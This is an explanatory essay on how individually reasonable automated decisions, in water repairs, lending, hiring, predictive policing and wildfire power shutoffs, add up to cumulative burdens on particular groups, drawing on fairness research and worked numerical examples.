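# How Individually Reasonable Automated Decisions Add Up to Unequal Burdens on Groups

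## What does it mean for reasonable decisions to add up to an unfair burden?

Automated systems now make or influence decisions about loans, job interviews, insurance, medical care and public services, usually one case at a time. Each decision can be sound by the standards of the organization using the system, even when together, over months or years, the decisions burden one group much more than another. Researchers in sociology, law and computer science have studied how this happens, mostly in separate literatures.

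In a hypothetical city, software schedules repairs to the water mains. Whenever the city's only repair crew is free, the software picks the job that restores water to the most households per crew hour. Houses in the Hillside district are farther apart, so a typical repair there restores water to 60 households in three hours, or 20 per crew hour. Elsewhere, a typical repair restores water to 100 households in four hours, or 25 per crew hour. Eight times in a year, a pipe bursts in Hillside on the same morning as one in another neighborhood. Each time, the crew fixes the other neighborhood's pipe first, so that neighborhood waits four hours for water and Hillside waits seven. Over the year, this adds up to 56 hours without water in Hillside and 32 elsewhere.

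A decision is "reasonable" here if it follows a stated rule, the rule serves a legitimate aim, and the estimates behind it are accurate enough for the purpose. The scheduler's decisions meet all three conditions. A reviewer who opens the file for one morning in March finds that two pipes burst, both were scored correctly, and a crew was sent to the one with the higher score. The reviewer could approve every file from the year this way, because no file records that Hillside also came second the time before.

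An unequal total can still be fair, and the city has a serious argument for its repair order. With a fixed list of jobs and one crew, starting with the jobs that restore water to the most households per crew hour keeps the total number of household-hours without water as low as possible. Each pair of bursts then causes 820 household-hours without water (100 households for four hours and 60 for seven), compared with 880 if the crew went to Hillside first. If the crew alternated, the average would rise to 850, less than 4% more, and over the year the Hillside households would lose water for 40 hours and the others for 44. Whether the original total is unfair depends largely on two questions that a review of one repair doesn't raise: whether people deserve equal treatment over the year or only job by job, and how much everyone else would lose if the burden moved.

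### The basic terms

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes the two steps behind most automated decisions. First, a model uses what an organization knows about a person to predict something it does not know yet, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. A decision rule then turns the prediction into an action. The simplest rule is a threshold. For example, if the lender requires a predicted chance of repayment above 0.80, an applicant at 0.83 gets the loan. Baumann notes that loan officers often present decisions to applicants that an algorithm has largely made.

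A burden is the harm or loss that a decision imposes, such as seven hours without water. A group is any set of people who share a characteristic, such as the 12,000 residents of Hillside in a city of 100,000. Discrimination law protects only some groups, such as those defined by race or sex, but burdens can also accumulate for the residents of a district or the speakers of a dialect.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
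|---|---|---|
| Cumulative burden | The total harm or loss that a person or group bears from many decisions over a stated period | 56 hours without water in a year |
| Static fairness | How fair one set of decisions is at one moment | In March, a lender approves 45% of applicants from each group |
| Long-term fairness | How fair decisions are over a period in which they may change the people and the data that later decisions meet | Two groups' average credit scores stand 20 points apart in the first year and 35 in the fifth |
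| Demographic parity | Equal rates of favorable decisions across groups | 45 approvals per 100 applicants in each group |
| Equal opportunity | Equal rates of favorable decisions among the people in each group who merit one | 40 of 50 good borrowers in one group and 24 of 30 in the other, or 80% in both |
| Impact ratio | A group's rate of favorable decisions divided by the rate of the most favored group | 27% divided by 45%, or 0.6 |
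| Four-fifths rule | The US rule of thumb that an impact ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny | 0.6 calls for scrutiny |

These measures can give different results for the same decisions. Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and that 50 in the first group and 30 in the second would repay. The lender approves 45 people from the first group, 40 of whom would repay, and 27 from the second, 24 of whom would repay. These decisions meet equal opportunity exactly, because the lender approves 80% of the people in each group who would repay. They miss demographic parity, because the overall approval rates are 45% and 27%, and they fall short of the four-fifths rule, because the second rate is only 60% of the first.

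Measuring equal opportunity also requires knowing who would have repaid, which lenders never learn about the people they refused. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that a disparity measured only among people with known outcomes doesn't guarantee anything about the disparity in the whole population. An organization's past refusals can therefore keep it from detecting unfairness.

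The four-fifths rule also has a legal weakness. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which tell US employers how to justify a hiring test that screens out one group more than another. The guidelines address disparate impact, which in US law means unjustified harm to a protected group from a practice that is neutral on its face. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines. The National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected a final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, though no final rule had yet appeared. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Auditors can still compute the impact ratio whatever happens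 to the guidelines.

Even a system that treats both groups alike can produce unequal outcomes in the limited run of decisions that people actually experience. If a system approves each applicant with a probability of one half, regardless of group, then after ten applicants per group there is about a 12% chance that the two approval rates differ by 40 percentage points or more. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) makes the general point that a fair classifier guarantees a fair sequence of decisions only in the long run, and only if the population stays the same.

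### Two neighboring problems

Some unfairness is visible in a single decision. Australia's "robodebt" system, one of Baumann's examples, miscalculated social security overpayments and pursued people for the money. Anyone who rechecked one of the faulty calculations could find the error. A US health care algorithm, another of his examples, used the cost of patients' past care as a stand-in for how ill they were, and so favored white patients over Black ones. Even with perfect arithmetic, that rule would serve its aim badly. Both systems fail the test of reasonableness, and an organization can repair them by correcting the calculation or the rule, but Hillside's scheduler contains no such mistake.

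The other related problem is "data drift", the engineers' term for input data that change over time. A model trained in a boom may misjudge loan applicants in a recession, because more of them now have irregular incomes. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) classes such cases as "distribution shift" and gives changes in the pool of loan applicants as an example. Drift can make a fair system unfair, but a burden can also accumulate without it. Even if the bursts in Hillside followed the same pattern every year and the software predicted every repair time correctly, the gap would still grow by three hours with each pair of bursts. The two problems overlap when a system's own decisions change the data and engineers may mistake the effect for a change in the outside world.

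### Where the idea comes from

The idea is much older than machine learning. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in 1942 of advantages that accumulate for some parts of the population without any proven difference in ability, and he developed the idea in a 1968 paper on scientific careers. He argued that eminent scientists get more credit than unknown ones for comparable work, and named this pattern the Matthew effect after a verse in the Gospel. His 1988 paper *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* describes two papers that the biologists Richard Lewontin and Jack Hubby wrote together and published back to back. The one with Lewontin, the better-known man, as senior author had drawn some 525 citations, and the other about 310. One paper described a method and the other its results, so reputation may not explain the whole difference. Still, each citing author could act sensibly and the total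 could come out skewed. Merton wrote that such gaps widen "until dampened by countervailing processes".

Merton wrote mainly about advantage, and the National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) applied the idea to harm. Its panel observed that researchers might find only a small effect of discrimination at each stage of working life, in hiring, evaluation, promotion and pay, and wrongly conclude that discrimination matters little. Effects could also pass from parents to children, or from one part of life to another, as when segregated housing limits access to jobs. An early incident could also make later ones more likely, so that the total effect exceeds the sum of the separate incidents. The panel added that the law treats discrimination as an event at a particular time and place, which makes it hard to apply to discrimination that is a process.

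The panel acknowledged that it had little evidence. It called its chapter on the subject "necessarily quite speculative" and described both the theory and the data as in their infancy. Its concept, cumulative discrimination, is also narrower than the Hillside problem because it starts from a discriminatory act, which investigators have to identify before they can trace its effects. In Hillside they would find no such act. The panel described one economic model that comes closer, in which poor communities pass fewer skills on to their members and racial gaps persist without any explicit discrimination.

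In his 2007 lecture *Race and Cumulative Disadvantage*, the communication scholar Oscar Gandy applied the idea of cumulative disadvantage to statistical decision-making. He credited the idea to the National Research Council panel and connected it to "rational" discrimination, the use of statistical averages to sort people by risk. He retold the economist Glenn Loury's story of taxi drivers who begin to pass Black men by because they believe Black men are more likely to rob them. Black men with other ways to travel then stop hailing taxis. Robbers make up a larger share of those who still do, so the drivers' caution looks better founded than before. Gandy also took up the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt's argument that a profiling method must spread benefits and burdens fairly, as well as be effective and efficient.

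Gandy's evidence on automated lending was mixed. He accepted that automated underwriting, in which software assesses mortgage applications, had helped more African Americans buy homes. But government data for 2006 showed that Black homebuyers were 2.7 times as likely as white homebuyers to receive a high-cost subprime loan, and 3.3 times as likely among people with high incomes. Gandy inferred that race was again influencing the process at some point. That is plausible, but the figures alone don't show whether the cause was the software, the pricing or the conduct of brokers. In *Coming to Terms with Chance*, Gandy (2009) extended the argument to the growing number of life decisions based on statistics. He believed these decisions widen the disparities between groups.

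Computer scientists came to the question through research on fairness. Most of their early work tested a model's decisions against a formula such as demographic parity, on one set of data, as if conditions would not change. Some then studied sequences of decisions, such as hiring in which one stage picks a shortlist and the next picks from it. In 2018 several papers modeled how decisions affect the people who receive them, including a study of lending by Lydia Liu and colleagues and one of police patrols by Danielle Ensign and colleagues. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) sums up the central finding since then, which is that imposing fairness at every round may fail to secure it over the whole period and may even harm the disadvantaged group.

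Two recent papers show how far that finding extends. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) identifies randomness and network effects as forces that can produce long-term unfairness even when every short-term decision is fair, efficient and based on merit. This is the closest the technical literature comes to the Hillside problem. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) is more hopeful. It uses a deliberately simplified model in which a decision-maker repeatedly selects people and thereby changes the population, and finds that simple investment policies can make long-term disparities vanish with little loss. The gap is therefore avoidable at least in a model whose designers know how selection changes people.

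### How the field is now divided

Gohar and colleagues (2025) sort research on long-term fairness into four settings. The largest, dynamic modeling, follows a system and its environment over many rounds of decisions. Work on delayed impact studies effects that appear only after a lag, such as a change in a group's average credit score. Performative prediction covers predictions that change the outcomes they predict. Distribution shift, which includes data drift, covers changes that arise outside the system. They acknowledge that the settings are hard to separate, except for distribution shift.

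They also distinguish families of fairness measures. Some compare the effort that rejected people in each group would need to win acceptance. Others total each group's outcomes over time, forbid favoring less qualified people, or trace how current decisions affect the causes of future data. For Hillside, only measures that total outcomes are much use, because households can't raise their scores through effort. In eight of the 13 entries in the survey's comparison of methods, decisions leave the environment unchanged, as the repairs do in Hillside. A system can thus build up an unequal total with or without a feedback loop, in which its decisions change the data or people that later decisions depend on.

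Gohar and colleagues say the tension between fairness at each step and fairness of the accumulated result needs more study. They also point out that current measures often cannot handle several protected groups at once, so a burden on, say, older women in one district could go unnoticed.

The subject has no single established name. Sociologists call it "cumulative disadvantage". Computer scientists use "long-term", "temporal", "sequential", "non-static" and "dynamic" fairness, often interchangeably, and those who study many organizations rejecting the same people use "outcome homogenization". The same term can even have opposite uses. *Energy Shields for Fairness* uses "short-term" fairness for the record accumulated up to any given point and "long-term" fairness for the limit of an endless sequence. Under these definitions, a year of unequal water outages would be a short-term problem.

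## How can small differences in single decisions grow into large ones?

In the water-main example, the gap grew by repetition: Hillside waited three hours longer than its neighbors at every pair of bursts, and the total increased only because pipes kept bursting. A gap can also grow by multiplication, when people must pass several stages and each stage removes a slightly larger share of one group. In a feedback loop, earlier decisions change the data or the people, which can widen the gap in each new decision. An auditor who compared this year's repairs with last year's would find the same three-hour gap in Hillside, but successive audits of a feedback loop could find a larger gap each time.

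### Repetition

After eight pairs of bursts, Hillside has gone without water for 24 hours more than the other neighborhood. After 80 pairs, the difference would be 240 hours, but the ratio of their totals would still be 1.75. A city that tracked only the ratio would miss the growing cumulative burden on Hillside.

Differences in property tax can build up in the same way. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) examines Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The county has long valued cheaper homes at a higher fraction of their sale price than expensive ones, so owners of cheaper homes pay a higher effective tax rate. Because the county revalues each area only every three years, one valuation error raises three annual bills. In 2021, the county began using a new machine-learning model in Chicago that removed about half of this bias. In an illustrative calculation, Liu estimates that the owner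 of a $200,000 home gained about $660 a year relative to the owner of a home worth about $543,000, or nearly $2,000 over a three-year cycle.

Harm doesn't always build up this smoothly. If a platform closes accounts after a fixed number of violations, for example, a small gap in error rates can become a large gap in lost accounts.

### Multiplication

Suppose job applicants must pass a résumé screen, an online test, a video interview and a final interview. At each stage, 90% of the remaining younger applicants and 85% of the remaining older ones pass. The impact ratio at each stage is 0.94, well above the four-fifths threshold.

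| Stages completed | Younger applicants remaining | Older applicants remaining | Impact ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 85.0% | 0.94 |
| 2 | 81.0% | 72.3% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 72.9% | 61.4% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 65.6% | 52.2% | 0.796 |

An auditor who checked the stages separately would pass all four, but the whole process falls just below four-fifths.

This calculation assumes that the stages are independent, so that passing one doesn't change an applicant's chance of passing the next. If all four stages tested the same skill, everyone who passed the résumé screen would pass the rest. Then 90% of one group and 85% of the other would remain at the end, and the ratio would still be 0.94. Most real hiring processes probably fall somewhere in between, so an employer can't work out the final ratio from the separate pass rates and has to count the people in each group who finish.

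The measured disparity also depends on whether the auditor compares success rates or failure rates. Older applicants are 1.5 times as likely as younger ones to fail any given stage, but only 1.39 times as likely to fail somewhere in the process (47.8% against 34.4%). In relative terms, compounding across stages therefore moves the groups' success rates further apart but brings their failure rates closer together.

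### Fair parts and unfair wholes

A process can be unfair even if every stage is fair by its own standard. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) gives one set of conditions under which fair stages make a fair process. It compares qualified candidates from a minority and a majority group. Suppose the minority candidates' chance of an interview is (1 + ε) times the majority candidates' chance, and their chance of an offer once interviewed is (1 + δ) times as high. Their overall chance of an offer is then (1 + ε)(1 + δ) times as high. If ε and δ are both zero, each stage is fair and so is the whole process.

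The proof requires the interview stage to give equal chances to people who could do the job. In practice, the staff who choose interviewees may look for a good résumé, and some capable people have never had guidance on writing one. Suppose that 100 people in each of two groups could do the job, but 80 in one group and only 50 in the other have good résumés. The company interviews everyone with a good résumé and then hires half of the interviewees from each group. Each stage treats everyone who meets its standard equally, yet the company hires 40 of the capable people in one group and 25 in the other, a ratio of 0.625.

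A company can sometimes correct such a gap at either the interview or the hiring stage. Bower and colleagues give the example of 100 equally qualified applicants, ten of them from a minority, who compete for 20 interviews and two jobs. With equal treatment, the company would hire 0.2 minority applicants on average. If it triples their relative chance at the interview stage, the average rises to 0.5, and tripling it at the hiring stage has the same effect. But a correction at a later stage can't always make up for a gap at an earlier one. If only one or two minority candidates get an interview, hiring them both may not be enough.

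Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, found a similar problem where separate decisions compete. Their main standard is individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar with respect to the task have similar chances. In one of their examples, an employer and a seller of household goods compete for a website's only advertising slot. Suppose the employer bids 80% of the time for each of two equally qualified women. The seller bids 60% of the time for one of them, a new parent, and 10% of the time for the other, and always wins if both bid. The new parent then sees the job advertisement 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.4), and the other woman sees it 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9).

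Each advertiser has treated people fairly for its own purpose, since the two women do differ as likely buyers of household goods. Dwork and Ilvento proved that such failures can occur for any two tasks that distinguish between people, however the website breaks ties. If the employer tries to correct the problem by bidding more for women in general, the extra advertisements may go mostly to women without young children. The average for women then improves, while women with young children still don't see the job.

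A person's result at a later stage can also depend on who else got through. In *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) considered a company that hires a team and later promotes its best performer, so the same employee might be promoted on one team but not on another. They showed that unfairness in such processes can be arbitrarily large even with only two stages, and that simple audits can't uncover it.

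### Feedback

Two police districts, East and West, have the same crime rate. By chance, the records list 6 incidents in East and 4 in West. Each day, software sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded incidents, where it finds and records one more. After ten days, the records list 16 incidents in East and 4 in West, and East's share of recorded crime has risen from 60% to 80%. After 100 days, it would be 96%. Because the patrol never visits West, the data cannot show that the two districts have the same crime rate.

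In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analyzed a less extreme rule, under which each district's chance of a visit equals its share of recorded incidents. They modeled it with an urn, which in our example would start with six red balls for East and four black balls for West. Each day, a ball drawn at random determines where the patrol goes. The ball is then put back, along with another of the same color if the patrol found an incident.

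On average, this rule preserves East's 60% share. After ten new incidents, the expected records are 12 for East and 8 for West, compared with 16 and 4 under the other rule. But in any one city, the share can drift far from 60% before it settles. Ensign and colleagues show that its final value is a random draw from a beta distribution set by the starting counts, here 6 and 4. West therefore has about a 25% chance of ending up with more than half of the patrols, and East has about a 9% chance of ending up with more than 80%. However long the system runs, it does not correct the split to reflect the equal true rates.

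The gentler rule also leads to a runaway imbalance when the districts' rates differ. If patrols find crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, the second district's share of visits eventually approaches 100%, although the true rates would justify about 52%. This can take a very long time. If both districts start with equal records, then on the model's average path, the second district's record has grown about 158-fold by the time the first's has grown a hundredfold, and the second district still receives only 61% of the visits.

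The process was faster in simulations by Ensign and colleagues, based on estimates of drug crime in Oakland, California. The two busiest districts had 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, and old records gradually dropped out of the data. Within 1,000 simulated days, the patrols converged on the busier district, although it had 56.7% of the two districts' incidents.

Their correction discards records in proportion to visits. If East gets 90% of the visits, the software drops 90% of the incidents that patrols discover there and 10% of those they discover in West. Suppose patrols find an incident on one visit in ten in both districts. Out of 1,000 visits, 900 go to East and find 90 incidents, of which the software keeps nine. The other 100 visits find ten incidents in West, and the software again keeps nine, so the new entries reflect the equal rates. In simulations, the same filter brought PredPol,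 a commercial policing program, close to the true ratio. The filter can work only if both districts keep getting some visits. If patrols always went to the district with the longer record, the software would discard every incident from East and receive none from West.

Residents' own reports of crime weaken the loop, because they also come from places without patrols. But when the researchers gave reports and patrol discoveries equal weight, the urn model still settled on the wrong ratio. They also assumed that both kinds of record match true crime rates, and warned that their correction may fail otherwise.

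### Five kinds of feedback loop

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, reviewed 24 papers and sorted feedback loops by what the decisions change.

| Loop | What the decisions change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who enters the process | Students from a group with low admission rates stop applying to a college |
| Individual | People's actual characteristics | Recommended news articles shift a reader's opinions |
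| Feature | People's recorded characteristics | A repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score |
| ML (machine learning) model | The data for training or testing the model | An employer learns how people perform only if it hires them |
| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A high interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default |

The patrols in East form an ML model loop, because the software gets data only from the places it sends police. One system can contain several loops, and Pagan and colleagues argue that lending can contain all five. The type of loop affects which remedies could work. Sampling and ML model loops can leave some people out of the data, while feature and outcome loops can distort the data about them. Better data could help in all these cases. An individual loop is harder to undo, because earlier decisions have changed the people themselves and accurate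 data will show a real difference between groups.

Zhang, Khalili and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, studied a sampling loop in which people leave a system that serves them poorly. They give the example of voice assistants, which recognize native speakers better than non-native speakers. If non-native speakers stop using the product, the company collects fewer recordings of them, and later versions may serve them even worse.

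In their model, a group's size in the next period is the number of current users who stay plus a fixed number of newcomers. Suppose 100 people from each group join every month. If 90% of the native speakers and 80% of the non-native speakers stay each month, the groups settle at 1,000 and 500 users (100 newcomers divided by the 10% or 20% who leave). The company then retrains its model on data in which native speakers outnumber the others two to one. If retraining changes the shares who stay to 92% and 75%, the groups settle at 1,250 and 400, and the non-native speakers' share of users falls from a third to less than a quarter.

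Zhang and colleagues proved that once the two groups' shares of users start to diverge, they keep moving in the same direction, provided that decisions always get better for a group as it grows and worse for the other group. This can happen even if the company enforces demographic parity or equal opportunity at every step, because neither rule necessarily equalizes whatever makes people leave. The company can keep the mix stable by giving both groups the same average error if errors drive people away, but it needs another rule if refusals do. The researchers tested these results on synthetic data and a standard income dataset, but they had to assume how users would react because the dataset doesn't follow people over time.

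Even a system that makes no errors can sustain inequality. *Dynamic fairness* (Paaßen, Bunge and colleagues, 2019) models an institution that offers something valuable, such as a loan or a job, to 50 people from a pool of 300, 100 of whom belong to a protected group. By assumption, the 50 people with the highest scores are the ones who would succeed, and the institution always picks them. In each round, a group's average score falls by half and then rises in proportion to the group's acceptance rate. These decisions satisfy equal opportunity, since everyone who merits acceptance gets it. Yet if the other group starts with even a slight lead, the lead grows until no one in the protected group is accepted.

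Demographic parity breaks this loop. It gives both groups the same acceptance rate and therefore the same boost, so their average scores converge. The best candidates in each group are then also the best overall, and parity no longer reduces accuracy. This result depends on favorable decisions always helping, and helping both groups equally. But a loan that a borrower can't repay may lower their credit score. Paaßen and colleagues acknowledge that their model is "not necessarily realistic" and present it as proof that such situations can exist.

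### When gaps shrink

Random errors tend to cancel out as decisions accumulate. In the earlier coin-toss example, the typical gap between the two groups' approval rates falls from about 22 percentage points with ten applicants per group to about two with 1,000. The typical gap in the number of approvals still grows, from about two to about 22, so chance can leave one group with more refusals in total even as the rates converge. Systematic errors don't cancel out because they keep affecting the same group in the same way, as when Chicago's old valuation method pulled estimates toward the average and so kept giving owners of cheaper homes valuations that were too high.

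Feedback can also correct an error. In a simulated video platform, Pagan and colleagues set the recommendation software to underestimate one group's interest in a video at the start. The underestimate disappeared as the software collected new data on what people clicked. But when they changed the rules so that users who got no recommendation left and newcomers tended to resemble those who stayed, a less interested group fell from 504 users to 89 out of 1,000. The software then lacked the clicks it needed from the people who had left.

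Liu cites a real case of correction, reported in Lambrecht and Tucker's *Apparent algorithmic discrimination and real-time algorithmic learning in digital search advertising* (2024). Certain search advertisements appeared more often after searches for Black names, because the algorithm had less data on those names and learned more slowly about them. The disparity faded as data accumulated. An organization can't count on this if its own refusals cut off the supply of data. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proposes accepting some people whom the current rule would refuse, within a limit, so that the data come to resemble the whole population.

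The gap in success rates can nearly vanish when an applicant has several chances and needs only one to succeed. Suppose the four hiring stages were instead four separate employers, and an applicant needed only one offer. If the employers decided independently, 99.99% of younger applicants and 99.95% of older ones would get at least one, although older applicants would still be five times as likely to get none. This benefit depends on the employers making different mistakes, and Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) warn in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* that when applicants repeatedly encounter the same algorithms, the same people can be rejected repeatedly.

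Dwork and Ilvento show that any two people's chances of at least one acceptance eventually converge as they get more attempts, but the gap between group averages can grow first. In their example, everyone in one group has a 75% chance at each attempt, while in the second group half have a 50% chance and half are certain to succeed. Both groups have a 75% success rate after one attempt, but after two the rates are 93.75% for the first group and 87.5% for the second.

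### Evidence from real systems

Repetition and multiplication can enlarge small differences through arithmetic that an organization can check against its own records. The case for runaway feedback still rests mostly on proofs and simulations. *FairSense* (2025), for example, includes a policing loop among its case studies but generates all of its crime incidents artificially.

In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated police patrols using real crime records from Baltimore. Over 300 days, they compared PredPol with two versions of traditional hot-spot mapping, which sends police to areas with many recent crimes. Under PredPol, the distribution of patrols across neighborhoods became less equal in every scenario. The same happened in 75% of scenarios for hot-spot mapping with a short crime history and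 37.5% with a longer one. Traditional methods can therefore create similar feedback loops, and in most scenarios PredPol was still fairer on average over the period.

The racial pattern was less consistent. The gap between Black and White neighborhoods' average share of patrols widened in half of the PredPol scenarios and a quarter of those for each hot-spot method. When PredPol used records of all crimes instead of only aggravated assaults, its patrols shifted toward White neighborhoods in most scenarios. Semsar and colleagues conclude that amplification can subside and return as the pattern of crime changes, whereas in simpler models it grows steadily. However, their simulation treats the police records as complete and leaves out any effect of patrols on crime.

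Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied a predictive system in a large urban area and found that the patrols it directed reduced serious property crime. If patrols prevent crime, there is less of it to record, which would slow the kind of loop that keeps the patrols in East.

Most field trials so far have not tested whether small differences grow over time. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared days when an algorithm chose patrol areas in Los Angeles with days when human analysts chose them, and found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests. But as Semsar and colleagues point out, the trial didn't examine where patrols concentrate after the algorithm has been used for a long time, so it can't rule out a feedback loop.

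Real systems can also narrow gaps. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection in which giving staff an algorithmic tool reduced harm to children, more for those in historically disadvantaged groups than for others. This is good evidence that adopting an algorithm need not widen disparities, though it doesn't show what would happen if later versions learned from the tool's own decisions.

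A gap between groups can also change without a feedback loop. In Cook County's southern suburbs, home prices in the cheapest fifth of neighborhoods nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022, while those in the most expensive fifth rose by about a quarter. Liu found that this shrank the over-assessment of cheaper homes by nearly a fifth before the county had changed any valuations. When the new model arrived in 2023, price growth had just stalled in the neighborhoods where it had been fastest, so the model set values there too high and did not make assessments fairer. The same model had halved the bias in Chicago two years earlier. To show that a system's decisions are widening a gap, researchers would therefore have to separate the effect of those decisions from that of outside changes.

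## Do the rules for cutting and restoring power burden the same neighborhoods again and again?

Electricity companies face the same kind of choice as the city with one repair crew. On dry, windy days, some of them switch off power lines that could start a wildfire. After a storm, they decide which neighborhoods to reconnect first. They make both decisions many times over the years, so a rule that puts one neighborhood at a slight disadvantage can repeatedly leave it without power.

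### Shutoffs that prevent wildfires

Shutting off a power line keeps it from starting a fire, but the places it serves may lose cooling, refrigeration and the use of medical equipment. When a company deliberately leaves demand for power unserved, engineers call it load shedding.

Suppose a power company must shut off one of two lines on each of ten days. The line to Canyon has a fire risk of 5.1, the line to Ridge has a risk of 5.0, and both serve the same number of homes. To minimize the remaining risk, the company shuts off Canyon's line, which leaves Ridge's risk of 5.0. It does the same every day, so Canyon loses power ten times and Ridge never does. If the company alternated, each district would lose power five times, and the average remaining risk would be 5.05, or 1% higher.

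In practice, utilities typically follow a fixed rule, cutting every line whose estimated risk, based on the weather, the vegetation and the line's condition, exceeds a threshold (Kody, West and Molzahn, 2022, *Sharing the Load*). With a threshold of 5.05, this rule would also cut off Canyon ten times out of ten.

Some researchers propose using an optimizer instead, a program that searches the whole grid for the best combination of lines to cut. This could keep more homes supplied at the same level of risk, but an optimizer that handles each day separately can still cut power to Canyon every day. Kody and colleagues designed one that accounts for past outages.

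### A running tally of outages

The program makes two calculations each day, the first of which ignores fairness. It uses forecasts of demand and of each line's fire risk to choose which lines to cut, minimizing a weighted sum of the share of demand that goes unserved and the share of the grid's fire risk that remains. In the researchers' tests, the weight on unserved demand ranged from 0.3 on the riskiest days to 0.6 on the safest.

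The second calculation can choose different lines, but the remaining fire risk must not exceed that of the first plan by more than 5%. Kody and colleagues note that an increase of this size may be within the error of the risk estimates. Within this cap, the program minimizes a weighted sum of unserved demand and a measure of unfairness. The company sets the weights.

The measure of unfairness uses a running tally for each "bus", a point where the grid delivers power to an area. After each day, the program multiplies the old tally by a "forgetting factor" of 0.9 and adds the new load shedding:

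new tally = 0.9 × old tally + the day's load shedding

An outage therefore counts in full in the next day's decision, but only 39% of it still counts in the decision ten days later.

Kody and colleagues tried three ways of using the tallies:

- Minimize the largest tally that any area will have at the end of the day.
- Multiply each area's planned load shedding by its existing tally, so that new outages count for more in places that have already had many.
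- Minimize the range, which is the difference between the largest and smallest tallies.

With the multiplication method, Canyon and Ridge would take turns. If Canyon loses power on the first day, its tally is 1 and Ridge's is 0, so cutting Ridge's line on the second day carries no penalty. Cutting Ridge's line leaves a risk of 5.1 instead of 5.0, which is 2% higher and within the cap. On the third day, the tallies are 0.9 for Canyon and 1 for Ridge, and Canyon loses power again.

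The cap limits how much this can help a place with a clearly riskier line. If the risk of Ridge's line were 4.8, sparing Canyon would raise the remaining risk by just over 6%, so Canyon would lose power every day, no matter how high its tally was. The tally also measures how much electricity goes undelivered, not how many people are affected or what share of their demand goes unmet. So a town of 500 homes that loses all its power has a lower tally than a city of 50,000 similar homes that loses a tenth of its power for the same length of time.

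Kody and colleagues tested the program on a standard model grid with 73 buses and 120 lines, mapped onto southern California and parts of Arizona and Nevada. They used real demand data and fire-risk forecasts for June 13–22, 2021, a high-risk period in that year's wildfire season.

| Method | Demand unserved | Fire risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| No measure of fairness | 13.7% | 92.8% |
| Multiplying by past tallies | 14.7% | 92.5% |
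| Minimizing the range | 43.7% | 92.5% |

Multiplying by past tallies spread the outages more evenly but left one percentage point more demand unserved. The remaining fire risk rose from 7.2% to 7.5% of the total, a relative increase of about 4%.

Minimizing the range also made the outages more even, but it more than tripled the unserved demand. Kody and colleagues suspect that the program narrowed the range by cutting off places it could have supplied. The same could happen on the third day in Canyon and Ridge. Cutting only Canyon's line would bring Canyon's tally to 1.9 and leave Ridge's at 1. If the program also left Ridge without power for most of the day, both tallies would be 1.9 and the range would be zero, although nobody would be better off.

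The other two methods don't reward needless outages, because cutting off an extra place can never improve their scores. Measures that only compare places with each other, such as the Gini index of inequality, can have the same flaw as the range. The weights matter too, and the range method gave more reasonable results when fairness counted for less. Fairness had three times the weight of unserved demand in the run that tripled unserved demand, but only a third of its weight in the run that multiplied by past tallies.

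These results may not hold for real power companies. The model grid has many generators and alternative routes for power, so the program could shut off many lines and still supply most customers. A grid with fewer routes might have fewer ways to share the outages.

### Who gets power back first

After a storm, US utilities generally restore critical infrastructure first, then businesses and industry, and then as many households as possible as quickly as possible. In *Socioeconomic vulnerability and differential impact of severe weather-induced power outages*, Ganz, Duan and Ji (2023) call this order "procedurally fair". They warn that it could still mean longer outages in disadvantaged communities, which tend to be farther from commercial centers and have often had less investment in their infrastructure.

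The last step in this order favors dense neighborhoods, much as the rule that put Hillside's water pipes second did. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in 2017, crews gave priority to densely populated areas. *Satellite-based assessment of electricity restoration efforts in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Román et al., 2019) found that households in the first of three stages of recovery earned almost twice as much as those in the later stages. The gap was widest in large cities such as San Juan. But whether the rule burdens poor people depends on where they live. It helped them in Camuy, Luquillo and Mayagüez, where people on low incomes live closer to the center or in apartment buildings.

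### Ranking neighborhoods by repair requests

Officials in Tallahassee, Florida, said they struggled to track in real time who had power after a hurricane, so they often ranked areas by the number of repair requests from residents. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Predict-Then-Optimize Framework for Equitable Post-Disaster Power Restoration*, studied the results after Hurricane Michael in October 2018. Areas with ten or fewer requests had outages 34.19% longer than areas with more than ten. Poorer areas also tended to wait longer, with a correlation of -0.61 between average income and outage length.

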